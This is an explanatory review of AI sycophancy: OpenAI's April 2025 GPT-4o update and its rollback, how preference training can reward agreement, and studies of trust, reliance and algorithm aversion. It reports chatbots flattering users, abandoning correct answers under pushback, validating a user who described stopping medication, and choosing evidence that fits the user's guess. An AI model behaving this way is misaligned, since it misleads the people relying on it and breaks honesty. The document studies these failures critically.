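# How publicized sycophancy failures affect public trust in AI and reliance on it

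## Sycophancy and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy, in research on artificial intelligence, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts or merits warrant. Researchers had studied it for several years before it became world news in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. Some of them saw the fault in their own chats, while other people learned of it only from news reports and social media. Such publicity may change people's trust in AI systems, meaning their belief that a system is able and honest enough to depend on, and their reliance, meaning what they do with a system's advice. A fall in trust or reliance can help or harm people, since someone who stops listening to a chatbot may avoid bad advice or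 miss good advice.

Sycophancy can shift the content of an answer towards the user's view, which is called stance adaptation. In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly named China. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologized and changed its answer to India.

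Sycophancy can also appear in tone, as compliments and reassurance, which are called praise. In April 2025 a Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a joke business that would sell excrement on a stick. In *30th April 2025*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius". According to the user, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

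*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A chatbot that confirms a correct sum is therefore not being sycophantic. Users have trouble spotting sycophancy because someone who asks a question without knowing the answer cannot easily tell whether the chatbot's agreement is deserved.

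### How training on human ratings can reward it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then to imitate examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and pick the one they like better. Developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices and score new answers. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores do not distinguish answers that raters liked for being right from answers they liked for being pleasant to read. If raters even slightly prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model learns that preference and training can strengthen it.

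Sharma and colleagues examined whether raters favor sycophantic answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They labeled each pair on 23 features and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also helped. They then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

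Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns a lean of this kind into more sycophancy. Take a question that carries a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief. Let *r* be an answer's reward and *β* the strength of the training. Average the quantity e^(*βr*) over the endorsing answers to get *m*₁, and over the correcting answers to get *m*₀. In the idealized case, training changes the share of endorsing answers by

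*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a positive scaling factor. Sycophancy therefore grows when *m*₁ exceeds *m*₀, and hardly moves when the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, because *p* is then close to zero. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so under strong training a few endorsing answers with very high scores can outweigh many well-scored corrections.

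Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using questions that contained a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the questions where corrections scored higher on average.

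Researchers have since disputed how much sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three human preference datasets and found only a weak preference for validation, often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

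The collections differ, however, in how often the more validating answer won when users made false moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, a public site whose visitors vote on answers to their own questions, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points. In a collection from annotators recruited across five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured a similar pattern, in which ratings favor agreement most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect that kind of rating. The studies are therefore consistent with a model picking up much of its sycophancy early in training and then suddenly becoming more sycophantic because of users' own ratings, which is roughly what OpenAI reported in 2025.

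### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their investigation for *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

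Users complained immediately, posting many screenshots on X and Reddit over the weekend. VentureBeat (2025) collected several of them. One account that often criticizes AI posed as a person who had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied in part, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user asked for an estimate of their IQ in deliberately misspelled English and got a figure of 130 to 145. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a third user, who asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

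Many of the best-known examples were tests of this sort, by people who knew the right answer and wanted to see whether ChatGPT would give it. Other reports described sincere use. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user whose friend had long asked ChatGPT about relationship troubles, at first with good results. The user wrote that ChatGPT now simply confirmed the friend's negative thoughts and recommended breaking up.

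Altman responded on Sunday 27 April, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though with some very good parts, and promised fixes that week. In another post, which Axios' *AI sycophancy* quotes, he put it more briefly: "It glazes too much." (To glaze someone is slang for flattering them.)

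Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new versions, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, compared them. The old version instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

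On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began rolling all users back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about a day. Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported. OpenAI published a short explanation that day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

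### What OpenAI said went wrong

In its first post, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback and too little to how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. As a result, it said, the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI wrote in its second post that engineers had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the company had put too much weight in training on the exchanges that users liked.

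OpenAI also named memory as a possible contributor. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and use them later, and the company had seen cases in which this made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues a year and a half later make the suspicion more plausible. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

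According to the longer post, OpenAI tested new versions with automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on trials by staff, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. The automated evaluations "generally looked good", and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

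None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade it. Under those rules, called the Model Spec, the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and should not be "a sponge that doles out praise" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). Tests for sycophancy already existed. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs, with the data, in 2023. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was breaking OpenAI's rules.

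Some hands-on testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account of these warnings differs somewhat from that of its employees. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both statements could be true if the concern never reached the formal review. In either case, the company relied on favorable metrics despite a warning from people.

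### A visible fault that some users liked

The sycophancy in the April 2025 update was easy to publicize because it showed in ordinary conversation. Anyone could type in a terrible idea and see ChatGPT praise it, without needing expertise or waiting for an outcome. Most failures of computer advice come to light through their results, such as when a forecast is wrong or a route ends at a closed road. But some forms of sycophancy are easier to see than others, so the publicity gave an uneven picture of the problem. Praise for an absurd business plan is obvious in a screenshot, but when a chatbot drops a correct answer after mild pushback, as in the rice example, readers who don't already know the answer see nothing odd.

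The update also pleased people. Users in the A/B tests liked it, and so, at first, did Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*. ChatGPT had been calling her outlines "amazing" and "a game-changer", and she enjoyed the compliments until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Others were put off sooner. One X user, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that his sister, who does not work in technology, was "having a hard time trusting it anymore" after days of constant validation. Sycophancy differs from errors such as wrong directions because users can enjoy it. These accounts are anecdotal, but they show that the same behavior can attract one user and repel another, and can do both to one person in turn.

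The rollback did not return ChatGPT to a version free of sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was the version released in late March, one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. Its technical documentation for GPT-5 listed "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's significant advances, which implies that GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy.

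Experts had doubted from the start that a quick repair was possible. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Goldman that fully removing sycophancy would take substantial changes in how developers build and train models. Adler warned her that training a model against flattery may only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, argued that any developer who shapes a chatbot's personality with A/B tests will end up with the same problem, and said that Microsoft's Copilot already had it.

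An episode like this could lead people to conclude that chatbots tell everyone what they want to hear, and to discount their advice even when it is sound. The sister who stopped trusting ChatGPT had good reason to doubt its compliments, but she might also come to doubt a correct answer about a medicine or a tax form, or to distrust other companies' chatbots.

The other danger is that people who hear that a fault has been repaired will trust the system more than it deserves. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It allowed for a metaphorical sense but answered that no evidence supports any human being literally a deity. The reply showed that the crudest flattery had gone, at least for that question, but such a question cannot detect whether a model gives in to users on points of fact. OpenAI's announcements did little to help individual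 users judge the advice they had already received. Georgetown Law listed as an open question how, if at all, the company had told people that, in their own conversations during those days, ChatGPT might have validated their doubts or urged them to act on impulse.

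## Trust, reliance and when each is appropriate

A person can believe that a chatbot flatters its users and still take its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on machines that take over human tasks, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust rests on beliefs about how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do.

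People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### How trust and reliance come apart

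Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". One reason is self-confidence, since people compare a system's ability with their own. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, if an accountant and someone with nobody else to ask lost equal trust in ChatGPT, the accountant might stop asking it about tax while the other person carried on.

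Reliance also depends on time and effort. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Lee and See report that people rely on faulty automation if they already know what the fault is, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. This evidence comes mostly from simulated industrial plants. If it carries over to chatbots, people who hear exactly how a chatbot errs should reduce their use of it less than people who hear only that it is unreliable.

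People's stated views of advice can differ from how they use it. In experiments that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to reject the automated aids. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar gap. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behavior when money was at stake. Their confidence in their decisions averaged about 83 out of 100 with either adviser and 79 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. A poll taken after a publicized failure can therefore record a real fall in trust without showing that anyone has stopped following AI advice.

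Trust can also be at the right level overall and still be of little use. Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's real ability calibration. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when ability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole. Specificity matters most for sycophancy, because a chatbot that leans towards its user's opinion may answer well when the user has not given one. Someone who hears about the April 2025 update and trusts all of ChatGPT's answers less has not made their trust more specific.

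### The four outcomes of advice

Lee and See's subtitle includes "appropriate reliance", but *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that they gave examples of its absence rather than a definition. Researchers now usually define it by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are appropriate. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

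Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so a person who rejects a wrong answer always gets the question right. The table compares a user who usually follows the AI with two users who have become more distrustful in different ways.

| User | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct answers |
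|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 82 |
| Distrusts everything more | 56 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| Distrusts selectively | 74 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 88 |

Blanket distrust reduces over-reliance from 14 cases to 10, but the user also rejects 20 right answers and now does worse than someone who copies the AI every time and scores 80. In a study that measured only over-reliance, blanket distrust would look like an improvement. Selective distrust gives up only two right answers and avoids eight wrong ones.

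Lower trust does not by itself mean better calibration. Each extra rejection gains a point if the advice was wrong and loses one if it was right, so more distrust raises the score only when over half of the newly rejected answers are wrong. The selective user meets that condition, because eight of the ten answers they newly reject are wrong. The user with blanket distrust newly rejects 24 answers, of which only four (17%) are wrong. That is hardly better than rejecting answers at random, since 14 of the 90 answers that the first user followed (16%) were wrong.

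Blanket distrust prevents four cases of over-reliance but causes 20 of under-reliance, so it would reduce total harm only if following a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as missing a right one. That could be true of advice to stop taking a medicine, but it is unlikely to be true of most things that people ask a chatbot.

### Counting the outcomes at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counted these outcomes in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep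 or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

On the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The totals behind these percentages include trials where the advice was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

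The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but they did not trust AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59. A participant's attitude to AI also did not predict whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. It is less certain why the groups differed in reliance when their trust was so similar. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public sample. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in reliance, but it could still reflect skill or familiarity with newer AI as well as military training.

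Kahn and colleagues also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, counting AI and human advisers together. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets were responding sensibly to the adviser's reputation, which is also what a news story about a chatbot changes. But the label did not help anyone pick out the wrong recommendations, because the correctness of each one was random.

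The study's under-reliance rates, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. They say they counted only trials on which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are consistent with counting all the easier trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and about 44% of trials had AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials; the published total is 516. If they did count all these trials, a cadet who answered correctly, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

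Measures based on switching have a further weakness that matters for sycophancy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a pair of measures called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those in which they began with a wrong answer and received right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person held firm, out of those in which they began with a right answer and received wrong advice. Both measures therefore leave out cases in which the AI agrees with a person's wrong answer.

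Both measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. A sycophantic chatbot produces such cases when it agrees with a user who is wrong and the user stays wrong. An older method, which compares only the advice with the final answer, counts these cases as over-reliance, but it cannot show whether the advice made any difference. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group that answers without advice.

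### What learning of sycophancy should change

Someone who learns that a chatbot is sycophantic should treat its agreement differently from its disagreement. A small calculation shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an adviser is right 80% of the time when honest. With probability *s*, the adviser instead ignores the question and agrees with the user.

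If the user is right, the adviser agrees either automatically or honestly, with a total probability of *s* + 0.8(1 − *s*). If the user is wrong, the probability of agreement is *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), because an honest adviser would endorse the mistake only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by

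(*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)) / (*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a user who is 60% sure has odds of 1.5. An adviser's agreement multiplies those odds by 4 if the adviser is honest and by 1.5 if the adviser agrees automatically half the time. If the adviser always agrees, the multiplier is 1, so the agreement gives the user no information.

Unlike agreement, disagreement remains equally strong evidence as sycophancy increases, though it becomes rarer. The adviser disagrees only when honest, so it does so with probability 0.2(1 − *s*) if the user is right and 0.8(1 − *s*) if the user is wrong. The factor (1 − *s*) cancels, so for any *s* below 1, disagreement cuts the odds that the user is right to a quarter of what they were. The table gives the results for a user who starts 60% sure.

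| Share of automatic agreement (*s*) | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement | How often the adviser disagrees | Correct answers if the user switches after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 27% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 27% | 22% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 27% | 4% | 62% |
| 1 | 60% | does not arise | 0% | 60% |

A user who hears that the adviser agrees automatically half the time, and so ignores it, goes back to being correct 60% of the time. A user who discounts only the adviser's agreement is still correct 70% of the time. So is a naive user who has never heard of sycophancy, because agreement leaves their answer unchanged whether they discount it or not. But agreement raises the naive user's confidence to 86%, when it should raise it only to 69%. This overconfidence does harm when confidence determines what the user does next, such as whether to ask a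 doctor or how much money to put into a business idea that a chatbot has praised.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found signs that people already discount a chatbot's support in roughly this way. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. People with opposite leanings still ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, although taking this support at face value should have moved them further apart. Their errors also shrank on tasks with a correct answer.

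The more sycophantic chatbot, whose arguments were 77% supportive, produced almost no convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the amount of sycophancy they are used to, and so allow for too little when a chatbot is more sycophantic than that. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.29 standard deviations closer together if they used AI at least weekly, but only 0.07 closer if they used it less often. Frequent users may differ in other ways, though, and the experiment did not vary what participants had heard about sycophancy, so it cannot show whether publicity taught anyone to allow for it.

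### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that an honest adviser catches 80% of the user's mistakes. But many mistakes are common, and a chatbot trained on human writing may share them. If an honest adviser caught only half of the user's mistakes, its agreement would multiply the odds that the user is right by 1.6 rather than 4, even without sycophancy.

A chatbot's disagreement is only at its strongest as evidence if the chatbot never objects automatically, and a developer who trains too hard against flattery might produce one that does. If a chatbot agrees automatically 40% of the time, objects automatically 10% of the time and is honest otherwise, a user who starts out 60% confident should drop to 38% after an objection, instead of 27%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot is equally likely to agree automatically whether the user is right or wrong. Its agreement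 is more informative than the calculation implies if it gives in more readily to users who are right, and less informative if it gives in more readily to users who are wrong.

Users also have to know *s*, and their own habits make it hard to learn. A person who checks surprising answers but accepts welcome ones unchecked will catch few of the errors that flatter them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows in an economic model that this habit alone can produce sycophancy, even if nobody rewards agreement, because users scrutinize answers less when those answers confirm their views. For similar reasons, someone who judges a source by how often it agrees with them will tend to overrate like-minded sources.

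Trusting a sycophantic chatbot is riskier in long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round chats with users who update their beliefs perfectly. In each round, the user stated a view. With a fixed probability, the chatbot replied with whatever claim best supported that view, true or false; otherwise it reported a randomly chosen piece of true evidence. The study ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and measured the share in which the user became at least 99% sure of something false. For users who assumed the chatbot was impartial, this share rose with sycophancy until it reached half.

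Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was, were misled far less often than unaware users. But when 10 to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, it still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot did. At 60% and above, the danger declined because the pattern became easy to detect, so a chatbot as blatantly sycophantic as ChatGPT was in April 2025 may be less dangerous to an informed user than a milder one. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose the ones that suited the user. It misled informed users more effectively than the one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

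### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in how a chatbot picks the reasons and examples it offers. In the model, a person uses data *d*₀ to assign each possible explanation *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀), and then tells the chatbot one of these explanations, *h*\*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world as it is, and after enough rounds the person would settle on the explanation that best predicts that evidence. A sycophantic chatbot replies with evidence drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution one would expect if the person's guess were true.

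If many people each give one explanation a 60% chance and its rival 40%, and they name the two to the chatbot in those proportions, the overall mix of evidence they receive will match what they already expected. The group therefore learns nothing, and its average belief in the first explanation stays at 60% however long they talk. But each person keeps receiving evidence that fits the explanation they named, and grows surer of it. This doesn't require wishful thinking, only that people assume the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

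Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology puzzle. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and had to work it out. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, their best guess and how sure they were of it on a scale from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them more sequences that obeyed the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but 2-8-14 proves it wrong.

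| Sequences that the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the chatbot's default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their loss of confidence was mostly justified, since seven in ten of them were still wrong. A fifth version was instructed to validate people enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The default chatbot's users did no better, which suggests that the choice of examples did more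 harm than the compliments, although the difference between these two versions could be chance.

Some of the comparisons are weak. Sequences that fit people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them led to statistically significant differences in confidence, but not in how often people found the rule. The most striking comparison, between the default chatbot and random sequences, was not one that Batista and Griffiths had planned. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of those who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Counting another 16% as failures would still leave that group's discovery rate near 25%, so dropout does not explain the result. The larger doubt is whether a short number puzzle with nothing at stake resembles a conversation about a marriage or an illness, where people start with firmer opinions.

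If a chatbot picks evidence only because it fits the user's guess, that evidence has a multiplier of 1 in the earlier calculation and should not change the user's confidence. But a user may not recognize 8-10-12 as agreement, because it looks like a fact about the rule. Users could not have learned about this form of sycophancy from the screenshots of April 2025.

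## What people do after seeing an algorithm make a mistake

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes predate chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied forecasting algorithms, meaning any formula or rule that turns evidence into predictions. They use "algorithm aversion" to mean avoiding such an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative, especially after seeing it make a mistake. In their example, a commuter who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late will probably dismiss the mistake, but may hesitate to use a GPS again if it makes the same one.

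### Five forecasting experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

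The model's predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27, so they would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own predictions.

In two more experiments, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, the model outperformed people by a wider margin. The task was to rank US states by how many airline passengers had departed from them in 2011. In the larger experiment, the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants by 8.3. After ten practice rounds, participants chose whether to be paid based on their own forecast or the model's for a single state. A perfect forecast paid $1, and each rank of error reduced the payment by 15 cents.

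Two tutorials, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, recalculated the results of the student experiment and the larger airline experiment from the public data. Their figures match the published ones.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model (students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
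| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model make forecasts cut the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24% in the student task and from 57% to 43% in the airline task. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's choices. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own again chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model's. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only participants who had watched the model beat them, the difference was statistically significant in the larger experiment but no longer in the smaller one.

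The remaining two experiments tested explanations for why people avoided the model. In one, 206 people all saw both sets of forecasts for business students, under three different pay rules. They avoided the model under every rule, and most of all when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned money. This lenient rule raised their confidence in themselves to 3.2 on a five-point scale, from 2.7 under the stricter rules, but did not lower their confidence in the model.

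In the other experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment does not fully explain the effect. Pride may contribute, though, because people chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves.

### Why confidence in the model fell

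Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the student task, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen its forecasts. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's errors significantly reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that compared groups. Seeing a human's errors significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of them, in which the human forecaster was a stranger.

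Confidence does not fully explain participants' choices. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have lowered their rating of the model to justify rejecting it.

Another measure from the larger airline experiment fits the proposal less well. Participants estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank perfectly and how many they would rank perfectly themselves. The control group expected 30 from the model and 17 from themselves. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15 from the model and only 9 from themselves. Those who had seen only their own errors expected 25 from the model and 8 from themselves. By this measure, people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's, and they took the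 model's mistakes as a sign that the task was hard for them too.

The initial expectations were also far too high. The control group expected the model to rank 30 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 perfectly, and the participants about 2. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later offered an explanation that relies less on dislike of algorithms. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they suggest that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a nearly perfect one. Human forecasts vary more, so they appeal to people who want that chance. The original data offer limited support for this, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast.

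### People who have not seen the errors

Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model more often than not, but the paper is often cited as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out this misreading and gives examples, including a paper that cited the experiments as evidence that people trust humans more than computers.

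Logg and colleagues ran six experiments of their own on people with no experience of an algorithm's errors. In several of them, participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 on the advice means that the person ignored it, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Within each experiment, all participants received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the first experiment, they guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight.

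| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

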